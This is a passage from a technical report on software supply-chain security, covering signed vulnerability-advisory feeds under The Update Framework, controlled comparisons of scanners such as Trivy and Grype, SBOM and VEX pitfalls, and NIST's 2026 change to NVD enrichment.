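An attacker can still serve last month's index together with last month's records, and every signature and hash will be valid. Serving an old version as if it were current is a rollback attack, which a version number counters. In a freeze attack, the attacker withholds updates so that the client keeps trusting what it has. An expiry date counters this.

Suppose a publisher issues a new feed every six hours, and each feed is valid for 24 hours. On Monday at 06:00 a client accepts feed 412. The publisher signed feed 409 eighteen hours earlier, so it remains valid until noon. An attacker then takes over the client's network connection.

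| Time | What the client receives | Signature | Version number | Expiry date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 06:00 | Feed 412 | Valid | Higher than 411 | Tuesday 06:00 | Accept |
| Monday 08:00 | Feed 409 | Valid | Lower than 412 | Monday 12:00, not yet passed | Reject as a rollback |
| Monday 12:00 onwards | Feed 412 again, or nothing | Valid | Unchanged | Tuesday 06:00, not yet passed | No error |
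| Tuesday 06:00 | Feed 412 again, or nothing | Valid | Unchanged | Passed | Report a possible freeze |

Only the version number catches feed 409, and only the expiry date catches the freeze. The freeze still works until the old feed expires, so if feed 413, published on Monday at noon, contains an advisory for the company's gateway, the attacker can hide it for 18 hours. A shorter validity period reduces this delay but leaves less time for copies to spread. Samuel and colleagues note that the period can't be shorter than one or two days where mirrors synchronise once a day.

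The version check works only if the client has stored version number 412. According to its source code on Docs.rs, the Rust client library tough requires a directory on a persistent file system, where it stores the latest metadata to detect rollbacks. Many companies run their scanner in a temporary container that starts empty each time. Such a container would accept feed 409 at 08:00 on Monday and reject it only from noon, when it expires. Operators can avoid this by giving the container persistent storage.

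The expiry check depends on the client's clock. An attacker who can set the clock back, for instance by impersonating an internet time server, can make an expired feed look current.

### The four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) specification combines these checks and divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys. It grew out of work by Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role "release". TUF does not interpret the files it distributes, so they can be advisories or programs.

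| Role | What it signs | Equivalent in an advisory feed | What an attacker gains from this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that clients should trust for every role | Keys that the publisher's staff keep offline and use rarely | Full control, because the attacker can appoint new keys for every role |
| Targets | Names, sizes and hashes of files | The index of advisory records, perhaps divided by ecosystem | Nothing immediately |
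| Snapshot | Version numbers of all the targets files | A list of which edition of the PyPI index belongs with which edition of the Debian index | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | Version and hash of the current snapshot, with a short expiry | The 24-hour stamp on the latest feed | A freeze that lasts until one of the other files expires |

The last column assumes that the attacker can also answer the client's requests. To plant a false advisory, the attacker needs either all of the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys or enough of the root keys.

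A client starts with a copy of the root file that came with its software. It downloads the small timestamp file first and stops there if nothing has changed. Otherwise it fetches the snapshot, then the indexes, then the records, checking the signature, version and expiry date of each metadata file and the hash of each record. These checks are the same whichever mirror it uses. In Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, an open-source project's adaptation of the framework for its own releases, mirror addresses "choose where bytes come from" and do not affect what the client trusts.

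In the framework's written procedure, a client that receives an unchanged timestamp version ends the update without an error, before it reaches the expiry test. In the example, a client that followed the steps literally would receive feed 412 on Tuesday and stop without testing its date. The implementer therefore has to test the stored copy's expiry date as well.

The division of roles suits ordinary software better than advisories. The specification calls for offline targets keys, and it forbids automated keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for files they may install. Staff can fetch a key from a safe for a monthly release, but a feed may change many times a day, so an automated process will probably sign the index too. If the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys all sit on one server, an attacker who takes over that server can publish false advisories that pass every check.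 Samuel and colleagues recommend doing automated signing on a machine that is not open to the public and then copying the results to the public server. This protects the keys if an attacker takes over the public server, but not if the attacker also reaches the signing machine.

The publisher can still recover by using the root keys to sign a new root file that names replacement keys, which clients switch to at their next update. The new file needs enough signatures from both the old and the new root keys. Clients step through every intermediate version, so even a client that has been offline for a year can catch up. Fedora, a Linux distribution, had no such mechanism when an intruder reached its signing server in 2008. It distributed its new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have held.

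An attacker with the timestamp key could issue feed version 9,000,000, and clients would then reject the genuine version 413 as a rollback, even after the key is replaced. The specification therefore tells clients to delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a proposal for AI package registries, the framework's threat model assumes a single trusted repository and includes no way to establish which registry has authority over a name. A scanner that reads both GitHub's and Debian's advisories can verify each feed, but it needs another way to determine which one applies to a given package.

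### Two keys out of three

Each role can require signatures from several keys. With a 2-of-3 threshold, three people hold one key each, and clients accept a file that any two of them have signed. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining each key over some period, independently of the others. The attacker needs at least two keys to sign a file that clients will accept.

- There are three ways to hold exactly two keys, so the chance is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.007125.
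- The chance of holding all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125.

The total is 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single key. The publisher can also lose one key and keep signing with the other two. If clients instead accepted a signature from any one of the three keys, the risk would rise to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. Browsers similarly accept certificates from any of the hundreds of certificate authorities they trust.

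The calculation assumes that the keys are compromised independently, which is rarely true. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with many keys will tend to store them together, where they offer no more protection than one key. One administrator may have access to all three machines. The same faulty software may have generated all three keys, which is why Samuel and colleagues advise using different libraries. If there is a 1% chance that a single event exposes every key, the total risk is at least 1%, which is higher than the calculated 0.725%.

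A threshold also can't help when the signers are honest but the file is bad. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) applies a hypothetical 2-of-3 rule to two well-known attacks. In the XZ Utils case, a maintainer using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in a widely used compression tool, and the rule would have required a second signature. In the SolarWinds case, the attackers altered the software during the build, so every signer would have approved the compromised product. Even in the XZ Utils case, a second maintainer who signed without studying the code would have let the back door through. An advisory feed with three automated signers has the same weakness if each one signs whatever the database exports.

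### Public logs and witnesses

In a split-view attack, an attacker with enough keys prepares a different version of the feed for one victim. The chatbot company might receive a feed 413 without the LiteLLM record while everyone else receives the complete feed 413. Both versions have valid signatures, the right number and a current date. The attack is hard to notice because each client sees only its own copy.

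A transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to, makes such an edition harder to hide. The operator combines the hashes of all the entries into a tree, which produces one short value, the tree head, that depends on every entry. If the operator altered or removed an old entry, the log would no longer match the tree heads that clients had saved. A client can refuse any feed that does not appear in the log, and the publisher can watch the log for feeds it did not issue.

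A dishonest log operator could show different clients different versions of the log. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for web certificates, calls on clients to compare tree heads to guard against this, but it leaves the method to future work, as *NovaFabric* (2026) points out. Comparing is difficult when clients can reach each other only through the server they suspect. *Fortress* (2026) explains that the server could alter the messages in which users compare what they have seen. Users could sign those messages, but they would have to get each other's public keys from the same server, which could substitute false ones. Scanner operators could compare tree heads by phone or over another network, but doing so for every update would be impractical.

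With witness cosigning, the comparison happens before the client accepts anything. Syta and colleagues propose a scheme in which the publisher sends each new statement to a group of independent witnesses and attaches their signatures. The client checks that there are enough signatures, without contacting anyone. An attacker who holds the publisher's key and controls the client's entire internet connection must then also control enough witnesses, or show them the forged feed and so put it on public record.

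A client must require enough witness signatures to prevent an attacker from getting two versions of the same feed accepted. Suppose there are four witnesses, one of whom may be dishonest, and the client requires three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so at least one honest witness would have to sign both versions of feed 413, which an honest witness refuses to do. If the client required only two signatures, an attacker could collect them from one pair for the false version and from the other pair for the genuine version. In general, tolerating f dishonest witnesses requires 3f + 1 witnesses.

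Collecting witness signatures is fast. Syta and colleagues collected them from 8,000 witnesses on a test network in about two seconds and combined them into one signature of about 100 bytes. A feed needs only a handful of witnesses. Finding independent organisations that will run a witness reliably for years is probably harder than collecting their signatures.

Witnesses can check that the numbers run in order and that only one feed 413 exists, but they usually can't tell whether a flaw is real. They could check somewhat more for advisories than for most data. *CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposes that independent parties check that a program matches its public source code before release. Witnesses for a feed could similarly rebuild it from the publisher's individual records and refuse to sign if one had disappeared without a withdrawal notice. The malicious-package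 record mentioned above would pass this test, since its publisher moved it to a folder for withdrawn records and kept it public.

### Genuine advisories with wrong contents

In July 2025 an advisory in GitHub's database mistakenly reported malware in stylus, an npm package for styling web pages. According to Checkmarx's *When Vigilance Causes an Outage*, npm replaced the package with a placeholder, and software builds that downloaded stylus began to fail. In a thread titled *Stylus* on the forum of Frappe, a framework for business applications, a developer describes no longer being able to build Frappe's container image. Checkmarx could not establish whether a person or an automated process was responsible.

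No defence in this section would have prevented the outage. The real publisher issued the advisory through its normal channel, so a signature on it would have been valid, and every client would have received the same current copy. Abu Ishgair, Okafor and colleagues (2025) accept a similar limit for SBOMs in *Trustworthy and Confidential SBOM Exchange*. Their system proves that nobody has altered an SBOM, but they consider it considerably harder to check that the SBOM is complete and accurate, because that requires comparing it with other sources.

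An operator can make the same comparison with advisories, for example by requiring a second source or a person's approval before blocking a package that worked the day before. This delays the block when the advisory is correct. If a malicious release steals credentials on installation, a few hours' delay may do more damage than a broken build.

### Whether HTTPS and a public history are enough

Much of this signing infrastructure may be unnecessary for advisories, because they are public. Several publishers keep them as files in a Git repository, where each commit's hash covers the previous commit as well as the files, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect changes to the history. Any reader might also notice if an attacker edited a well-known record. Kalu and Davis, who argue for signing, concede that it can be redundant for direct downloads from a well-protected registry over HTTPS.

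Expiry dates also have drawbacks. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the signing-tool project Sigstore, calls them by far the most controversial part of the framework. The publisher has to sign a fresh file on schedule even when nothing has changed, and a single missed signing can cause warnings or failures for every user. The post considers expiry dates reasonable for critical systems with staff on call day and night, but does not recommend them for most open-source projects, whose infrastructure is often closer to a hobby computer under somebody's desk.

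But Git's protection covers only people who clone the repository and compare histories. A scanner that downloads an archive of the records doesn't get this protection, and an attacker on the hosting server could send a different archive to one client. Attackers do break into registries. Kalu and Davis cite a 2013 attack on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, after which its operators had to rebuild the service and verify its packages. A mirror whose copying job has stopped will also serve old advisories, even over a valid HTTPS connection.

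For a company whose scanner queries a large publisher directly, HTTPS is probably adequate, since an attacker able to defeat it could more easily attack the gateway. HTTPS becomes less adequate with each copy between publisher and scanner. A signed index with a version number and a date protects those copies with moderate effort, if the publisher can keep up the signing. Thresholds and witnesses make most sense for a feed that automatic updaters act on without human review. Any scanner can also display the age of its newest advisory, which would reveal many accidental freezes without cryptography.

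### When verification fails

The Update Framework requires a client to discard a file that fails a check and report the reason, but it leaves the next step to the application. A system that stops after a failed check fails closed, and one that continues fails open. If a scanner in a release process fails closed, no new software goes out until the feed passes.

Failing closed lets an attacker on the network easily halt releases, including the urgent upgrade that would fix the vulnerability the attacker is exploiting. It also turns the publisher's mistakes into outages for its users, and after a few of these, staff may switch the check off for good. Failing open lets the attacker disable the scanner by blocking one address, and releases would then proceed with zero alerts, as if the software were clean.

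If a new feed file fails verification, a scanner can reject it, scan with the last feed that passed, and mark the result as out of date. Old advisories are still useful. For example, the PyTorch flaw from 2025 will appear in last week's feed as well as today's. The operator also needs a limit on how long to rely on an old feed, such as blocking ordinary releases after three days without a valid one while letting a named person approve security fixes. The limit should be shorter for more exposed software, such as a gateway open to the internet, than for an internal test machine.

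An expired feed or a failed connection usually has an innocent explanation. An invalid signature or a lower version number is more suspicious, though a damaged download or a lagging mirror can cause either. A sensible first response is therefore to try another mirror and alert somebody if the problem persists.

An automatic updater should be stricter than a scanner, because it changes the software. If it cannot verify an advisory, it should leave the installed version alone and ask a person to decide. Publishers can make these interruptions rarer by re-signing the feed well before it expires. Sigstore's post suggests refreshing two or three times as often as necessary and sending an alert at every failure. A feed valid for 24 hours and signed every eight hours would lapse only after three missed signings in a row.

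## Controlled tests of vulnerability scanners

Researchers can test a scanner by running it on software with known flaws and measuring its recall, the share of those flaws it reports. A scanner that finds 172 of 250 known flaws has a recall of 172 ÷ 250, or about 0.69. An operator can hardly measure recall in daily use, because nobody has a list of the alerts the scanner missed. A controlled test supplies such a list, but any errors or omissions in it make the results less reliable.

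### A thousand advisories and five tools

To build their list, Mandl and colleagues chose well-known packages from PyPI, npm, Maven (for Java) and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET), queried OSV for the advisories that apply to particular versions, and kept 250 results from each ecosystem. On 28 March 2026 they ran five tools and services on the same package versions. Their manuscript has not been peer reviewed.

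The researchers gave the same SBOM to Trivy, the commercial scanner Snyk, and Dependency-Track, an open-source platform that monitors SBOMs for new flaws. They sent package names and versions directly to the other two tools, GitHub's advisory database and Sonatype's advisory service, OSS Index. They ran everything twice, with identical results, then rebuilt the list to confirm that OSV's answers had not changed during the four-hour run.

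In the table, overlap is the share of a tool's reports that also appear on the list. The last column shows this share recalculated from the published counts.

| Tool or service | Recall, all ecosystems | Recall, PyPI only | Overlap as published | Overlap from pooled counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| GitHub | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Dependency-Track | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
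| Snyk | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| OSS Index | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Trivy missed 39 of the 1,000 entries and OSS Index missed 386. For a company that runs mostly Python software, the PyPI column matters more, and its order is different. Snyk and Trivy are almost level there, and Dependency-Track comes last, missing 78 of 250 entries. Mandl and colleagues point out that the list includes advisories without a CVE number, which disadvantages tools that rely on those numbers. However, only 47 PyPI entries lack one, so this can explain at most 47 of Dependency-Track's 78 misses.

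Mandl and colleagues list 430 components, but their frequency figures show that these are versions of only about 83 packages. The npm part has eight packages, and one of them accounts for 200 of the 250 entries. That package is almost certainly Vite, a tool for building websites, in 20 early releases from 0.1.0 to 0.10.0. OSS Index's npm recall of 0.32 therefore depends mainly on how well Sonatype covers old versions of a single program. Without npm, OSS Index's recall over the remaining 750 entries would be 0.71.

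Mandl and colleagues also checked whether the gaps between tools could be due to chance by comparing the entries that one tool found and another missed. They found no reliable difference between Trivy and GitHub, or between Dependency-Track and Snyk, and called every other gap significant. The test overstates the certainty of these results, partly because it counts both of the identical runs. Trivy found 13 more entries than GitHub, but the test's counts, 96 and 70, differ by 26. The other gaps would still be clear if each entry were counted once. The Vite entries are a bigger problem. A tool with a Vite advisory in its database will probably find it in all 20 releases, and the test treats these as 20 independent successes.

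### Extra alerts are not always false

For all five tools, the published overlap total is the average of the tool's ecosystem results, but the formula printed beneath the totals divides a tool's matching reports by all of its reports. OSS Index had 614 matching reports and 237 others, so the formula gives 614 ÷ 851, or 0.72, rather than the published 0.80. Averaging its four ecosystem results gives npm, where 79 of its 80 reports matched, as much weight as PyPI, where 195 of 367 matched. OSS Index drops from first place to third when the reports are pooled, which weakens the suggestion by Mandl and colleagues that it may suit users who prefer fewer, more reliable alerts.

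Even the pooled figures are a poor guide to how often a tool is wrong. Mandl and colleagues note that a report missing from their list may still describe a genuine flaw. This is likely because they kept a limited number of advisories for each package version and stopped when an ecosystem reached 250 entries. No version has more than ten. If OSV had advisories for fifteen flaws in a version and the list kept ten, a scanner could correctly report all fifteen, but five of its reports would count as false positives.

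The effect appeared in a repeat run on 10 April. By then a new Vite advisory had replaced an older one on the list for each of the 20 releases, although the older one was still in OSV. Dependency-Track, Snyk and Trivy each gained 20 false positives in npm, and their number of matching reports stayed the same, as expected if they correctly reported both advisories.

GitHub's low overlap probably has a similar cause. OSV imports GitHub's advisories, so few of GitHub's 931 extra reports can be flaws missing from OSV. Some may come from the researchers' own code, which had to compare versions with GitHub's ranges because they queried a database rather than running a finished scanner.

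The repeat run also showed that scanner results can become outdated within 13 days. Trivy went from 240 correct findings to all 250 on the same Maven list, so either its data or its matching must have changed.

Using OSV as the answer key creates a bias that repeat runs cannot remove. If OSV gives the wrong version range, a tool that copies the error scores well, while a tool with the right range is marked as having a miss or a false positive. Mandl and colleagues consider the bias limited because OSV combines many sources. They add that only Dependency-Track could have read OSV directly, and they had switched that source off. But their overview lists OSV among the data sources of Trivy, the tool with the highest recall. The 0.96 is best read as agreement with OSV, which is still useful to a Python operator who trusts OSV.

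### Silent failure

A missed flaw does less damage if the scanner reports that it could not check the component. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, tested whether scanners do this. They wrote 16 small SBOMs in CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, and grouped them into eight scenarios. Each file contained something that the standards allow or that real files get wrong, such as a component without a version. They ran seven tools on the files and compared the output with what they expected.

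They call a result a silent failure when the tool neither gives the expected output nor warns the user. A warning has to identify the component and the reason. A message such as "At least one component could not be resolved" does not qualify, since the user can't tell which component to investigate. By this standard, the notice that pip-audit prints for CUDA builds of PyTorch would probably count as a warning.

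The seven tools were Dependency-Track, Snyk's command-line program, the open-source scanners Grype, Bomber and dep-scan, and the commercial services FOSSA and Vulert. Five of the 16 results show most of the differences.

| Content of the SBOM | Expected result | Warning | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed component with a CPE name only | Dependency-Track | Snyk | Bomber, dep-scan, FOSSA, Grype, Vulert |
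| Flawed component with a purl only | All seven, but dep-scan and Grype only after a correction to the file | None | None after the correction |
| Purl without a version | Bomber, FOSSA, Vulert, and dep-scan and Grype after the same correction | None | Dependency-Track, Snyk |
| Name and version but no identifier | dep-scan | Grype, Snyk | Bomber, Dependency-Track, FOSSA, Vulert |
| VEX statement that the product is not affected | Dependency-Track | Grype | Bomber, dep-scan, FOSSA, Snyk, Vulert |

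Dependency-Track passed the CPE test because it looks up every identifier in the file. Bomber, dep-scan, Snyk and Vulert search only by package, and only Snyk reported that it had skipped the component. FOSSA displayed the component with its CPE name but did not use the name to look for flaws, so a user could easily assume that FOSSA had checked it.

Grype does support CPE, but a bug suppressed the results in the version that Rosso and colleagues tested. Its developers fixed the bug in the next release, 0.88.0. The researchers reported their findings to all the vendors before publication and describe the results as a snapshot, so the table may be wrong for current versions.

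The correction in the second row concerns an optional field. A CycloneDX file can state a component's version in a separate field as well as inside the purl. Grype and dep-scan read only the separate field. If it was empty, they ignored the component without a message, even though the purl contained the version. An operator who generates an SBOM with one tool and scans it with another could lose every alert this way.

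Scanners have no agreed way to handle a purl without a version. A scanner can report every known flaw in the package, which produces false alerts, or skip the component, which may hide a real flaw. Rosso and colleagues accept that either policy can be reasonable if the documentation explains it, but they criticize Dependency-Track and Snyk for skipping the component without any notice. The case is common enough to matter, since they found 22,320 purls without a version in a public collection of more than 78,000 SBOM files.

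They also examined four SBOMs from a large European company, produced by two commercial security providers. More than 100 components had no identifier, even though the files gave the vendor, name and version, which a tool could have used to construct one. Four of the seven scanners would skip such components without reporting it.

Dependency-Track produced the expected result for 13 of the 16 files, more than any other tool. But six of the 16 depend on looking up a CPE name, and Rosso and colleagues say they did not design the test to rank tools. For an inventory of Python packages with complete purls, CPE support makes little difference. A newer version of Dependency-Track had the lowest PyPI recall in the test by Mandl and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a tool can parse an SBOM well and still lack advisories for some of the packages in it.

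### Filtering with VEX

In the last row of the table, the flawed component was in the product, but the same file contained a VEX statement that the product was not affected. Only Dependency-Track dropped the alert, and only after a manual trigger, so an automated process that uploads an SBOM and reads the results would still show it. Grype warned that it could not use the statement because it does not support VEX in the CycloneDX format. FOSSA acknowledged the statement in its interface but left the alert in place.

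These failures waste staff time but leave the flaw visible. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) tests for the more dangerous error, in which a VEX statement hides a flaw that the software can reach.

The researchers wrote four small Java applications. Each depends on a library, lib1, which depends on version 2.8.1 of log4j-core, a logging library with known flaws. Three also use the vulnerable class in log4j-core directly, without declaring that dependency. One names the class in its code, one reaches it through an interface that selects the class at run time, and one looks it up from a text string. The fourth application never calls the class. All four SBOMs look alike because the tool that generates them records only declared dependencies.

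The researchers first scanned all four applications with Grype, Trivy and CVE-Bin-Tool, another open-source scanner, without any VEX data. All three scanners flagged every application. The alert for the fourth application was false but unavoidable, because these scanners check whether a component is present, not how the code uses it. The test design refers to Log4Shell, the 2021 log4j flaw, but the scores are for CVE-2017-5645, another flaw in the same library.

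They then supplied a VEX statement that lib1 is not affected. Such a statement should cover only lib1's own use of log4j-core, so the alert should have been dropped for the fourth application and kept for the three that use the class directly.

- Grype and CVE-Bin-Tool kept all four alerts. They looked for a product that matched the statement, and the products they were scanning were the applications, not lib1.
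- Trivy dropped all four alerts. It matched the statement to log4j-core itself and suppressed the flaw everywhere, including in the three applications that use the vulnerable class.

No scanner could have produced the right answer from these files alone, because nothing in the SBOMs distinguishes the fourth application from the others. The same problem could easily arise at the chatbot company. Suppose the supplier of a document-search package declares that the package never uses PyTorch to open an untrusted file, but the company's own script uses the same installed copy of PyTorch to call `torch.load` on files that customers upload. A scanner that applied the supplier's declaration to every use of PyTorch would also remove the alert for the company's script.

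This also limits how far Trivy's recall of 0.96 applies in practice, because Mandl and colleagues ran it without VEX data. On the three vulnerable Java applications, Trivy found every case without the VEX statement and none with it.

A better inventory might solve part of the problem. Rasheed and colleagues wrote a prototype that reads compiled Java code and adds the missing dependencies to an SBOM. It found the direct use of log4j-core in the first application and added no false dependencies for the fourth. It missed the applications that choose the class at runtime or look it up by name. As with call graphs, a similar tool for Python would probably miss more.

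Other researchers have compared VEX tools on container images, which are closer to what most operators run. Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid examined seven tools, including Grype, Trivy and Snyk, and found little consistency among them, according to Rasheed and colleagues. When tools disagree about the same image, at least some of the results must be wrong or incomplete, but without known correct results an operator cannot tell which. The tool with the fewest alerts may be the one that misses the most vulnerabilities.

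### Evidence from running software

A tool could observe what the software does instead of relying on a supplier's statement. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues propose such a system for AI agents in *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (May 2026, hosted by the University of Oxford's research archive). It starts from an SBOM and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which extends the inventory to items such as models and datasets. It then records the software's environment and activity as it runs, works out whether the conditions for exploiting each flaw are present, and issues a signed VEX statement that others can verify by replaying the run.

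They report a precision of 0.96, meaning that 96% of the flaws the system labels exploitable really are, and a recall of 0.92. They give an F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), of 0.93, though the rounded figures would give 0.94. They also claim up to 42% fewer false positives than simply matching an SBOM against CVE records, and say that adding the AI inventory changed the verdict in 31% of cases involving AI-specific items.

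These results come from about 10,000 component entries in synthetic workloads of 50 to 5,000 components. The researchers decided which flaws in these workloads counted as exploitable and under what conditions, and their system had to recover those decisions. Radanliev and colleagues state that their results show feasibility and improvement over static matching, and they do not claim accuracy in real deployments. The 42% is the best case, measured against a baseline with no filtering.

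A miss in the scanner tests means that an alert never appeared, but here the system would issue a signed statement that an exploitable flaw is harmless, and downstream scanners would remove the alert. At the reported recall of 0.92, that could happen to 8 of every 100 exploitable flaws. Observation also covers only what the software did during the test, and an agent in real use may later receive its first request to open a model file.

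### Errors in the inventory

In all the scanner tests described so far, the researchers prepared the inventory. Operators have to generate their own, and the choice of generator affects the results. Benedetti and colleagues studied this for Python and found, according to Rosso and colleagues, that incorrect or incomplete SBOMs have a major effect on which flaws scanners detect. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the same scanner can report different flaws for the same inventory in different file formats.

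The combined effect can be large. In a comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues, nine tools scanned the same application and reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) cites this result and the advice not to rely on any single scanner. In tests by Mandl and colleagues, all five tools started from the same package list, and four found at least 90% of the entries. If the nine tools behave similarly, advisory data alone cannot explain so wide a range. Much of it probably arises earlier, when each tool identifies what the application contains.

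A component can go missing from an inventory when it is renamed. In a second experiment, Rasheed and colleagues used a copy of a vulnerable log4j component that its publisher had released under a different name and version. They described the copy in four SBOMs, with and without a note linking it to the original in each of the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX. Grype, Trivy and Google's OSV-Scanner found the flaw only in the SPDX file with the note. CVE-Bin-Tool did not find it in either SPDX file, and no tool found it in either CycloneDX file. An SPDX file has to list the original package in order to link to it, so the three scanners that found the flaw may have matched that entry rather than the copy. Rasheed and colleagues are similarly cautious about this result.

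Reddypalle and colleagues measured what share of the files in a container image is missing from package records. They took Debian and Ubuntu images from the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub, the largest public site for container images. They excluded each image's first layer, which usually comes from another supplier, and checked the remaining files against the operating system's package records and the folders where languages such as Python install their packages. Every image contained files that belonged to no known package. These made up 30% of the files on average, with a median of 21%.

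Most of these files are harmless. Reddypalle and colleagues wrote Darkfiles, a program that follows references from the command that starts the container and looks for signs of secrets such as keys. This reduced the files worth examining to about 1%. These included pre-generated login keys in an image for Jenkins, a widely used automation server. Everyone who ran the image had the same keys, so an attacker could impersonate one of its machines. No scanner would have reported this from an SBOM, because the keys are not a package and nobody had yet published an advisory.

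The 30% probably understates the gap for an AI image, because Darkfiles counts every file in Python's standard package folders as known, so a flawed C library copied into a Python package would not count towards it. However, the figure counts files, not flaws, so it does not mean that a scanner misses 30% of the vulnerable software. A study by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which Reddypalle and colleagues summarise, comes closer to measuring how much software the tools miss. Of more than 3,500 Docker Hub images, 51% had manually installed software, and well-known SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

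An inventory can also list the right component with the wrong version. Reddypalle and colleagues found 57 Jenkins plugins that contained a different version of a library than their records declared. If the declared version is safe but the one in the plugin is not, even a scanner with perfect recall would report no problem.

### From a test score to a running gateway

Errors in matching compound errors in the inventory. If the chatbot company's SBOM captured 80% of its flawed components and its scanner recognised 94% of those, it would raise alerts for about 75% of them. The 80% is invented for the example, and none of these studies measured it for an AI system. The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated, but the components that an SBOM tool misses may also be the ones that advisories describe badly.

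Recall also counts every flaw equally. A scanner could find 94 of 100 flaws and miss the one in the gateway's login code, which attackers on the internet can reach, while reporting dozens in packages that the gateway never uses. So a recall of 0.94 cannot be converted into a probability that the service is safe. The tests by Mandl, Rosso and Rasheed covered ordinary packages but not model files or agent skills, and they did not check whether the scanners themselves were safe to run. Trivy had the highest recall, but an unpinned installation of it exposed LiteLLM's build in March 2026.

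Within those limits, controlled tests are very good at finding specific defects, as with the Grype bug. Operators can run the same kind of test on their own systems, using the test files that Rosso and colleagues published for this purpose. The company could build a test copy of its gateway image with LiteLLM 1.82.3 and a CUDA build of PyTorch 2.5.1, then check whether its normal scan reports CVE-2026-42208 and CVE-2025-32434. It could also copy in an old native library without a package record, such as one with a well-known image-decoding flaw. Staff should repeat the scan after every scanner update and whenever they change the SBOM generator or start using VEX statements. The scan will probably miss the copied library, so someone will need to track advisories by hand for any real component added the same way.

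## Gaps and delays in the public vulnerability databases

In the controlled tests, researchers checked scanners against flaws that OSV already listed. Operators also run software with flaws that no database lists yet, or that a database lists without the product name and version range a scanner needs. The NVD long aimed to supply those details for every CVE record. Its analysts fell behind in 2024, and since April 2026 they have completed only selected records, while the number of new records has more than doubled.

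### What the NVD adds to a CVE record

The organisation that assigns a CVE number writes the original record. Syed (2026), in *Never Emitted*, counts 543 such organisations in August 2026, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project. A record must contain a description, links and a list of affected products, but the severity score and weakness type are optional.

The NVD copies each new record automatically within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). Its analysts then add a severity score, a weakness type, and the CPE names and versions of the affected products, a step NIST calls enrichment.

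A scanner that depends on CPE names reports nothing for an entry that lacks them, even if the entry's English description identifies the flawed package. The result looks the same as for a product with no known flaws.

If a company blocks releases only for flaws that score 7 or higher, a flaw with no severity score may pass even though the scanner found it. The company needs an explicit rule for unscored flaws, such as treating them as high severity until someone has reviewed them.

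### From errors to a backlog

Researchers had criticised the NVD's data before its analysts fell behind. In *Cleaning the NVD* (2020), Anwar and colleagues found inconsistent vendor and product names, unreliable publication dates, and errors in severity scores and weakness types, and proposed automatic corrections for many of these problems. Their audit mainly covered the quality of the entries, but since 2024 the larger problem has been incomplete entries.

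The breakdown at the National Vulnerability Database began in February 2024, when NIST's contract for the analysts lapsed. *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, 2026) gives the US government's findings. *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that NIST had two years' notice that it needed a new contractor, but the programme lacked adequate staff until late November 2024. CISA also stopped contributing money that year. NIST promised to clear the backlog, then around 13,000 records, by September 2024, but the backlog had passed 27,000 by the end of 2025.

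Some of the analysts' work was unnecessary. Nearly 80% of submissions already had a severity score from the submitter, but the analysts calculated another one. In May 2024 CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, which used the same contractor as the NVD and often did the same tasks for the same flaws.

### NIST's change of April 2026

NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to enrich every CVE. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period a year earlier. NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell further behind.

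They now give priority to three groups of flaws, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists in detail:

- flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit;
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses;
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which covers operating systems, container environments, web browsers, identity management, network protection, backup tools and similar products.

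A library qualifies as critical software only when a product in one of these categories includes it and needs it to work. The list does not mention model servers or AI gateways, though federal agencies may well use some of them. NIST's analysts did process the Starlette flaw CVE-2026-48818 in June, so Python libraries are not excluded, but an operator can't count on NIST to process the flaws in any given package.

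Other flaws still enter the NVD, labelled "Lowest Priority". NIST moved the backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". The backlog contained no flaws from CISA's list, because the analysts had always handled those first. Users can email NIST to ask it to schedule a particular record, which it will do "as resources allow".

NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the submitter had provided one, which seems sensible given the duplication that the Inspector General found. A riskier change is that analysts no longer re-examine every enriched record that its issuer later modifies, but only those where they know the modification materially affects the data they added. If an issuer discovers that a flaw also affects an older line of releases and extends the range, but nobody tells NIST, the NVD's range could stay too narrow, and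 a scanner would still not flag the older releases.

### Where the numbers stood in November 2026

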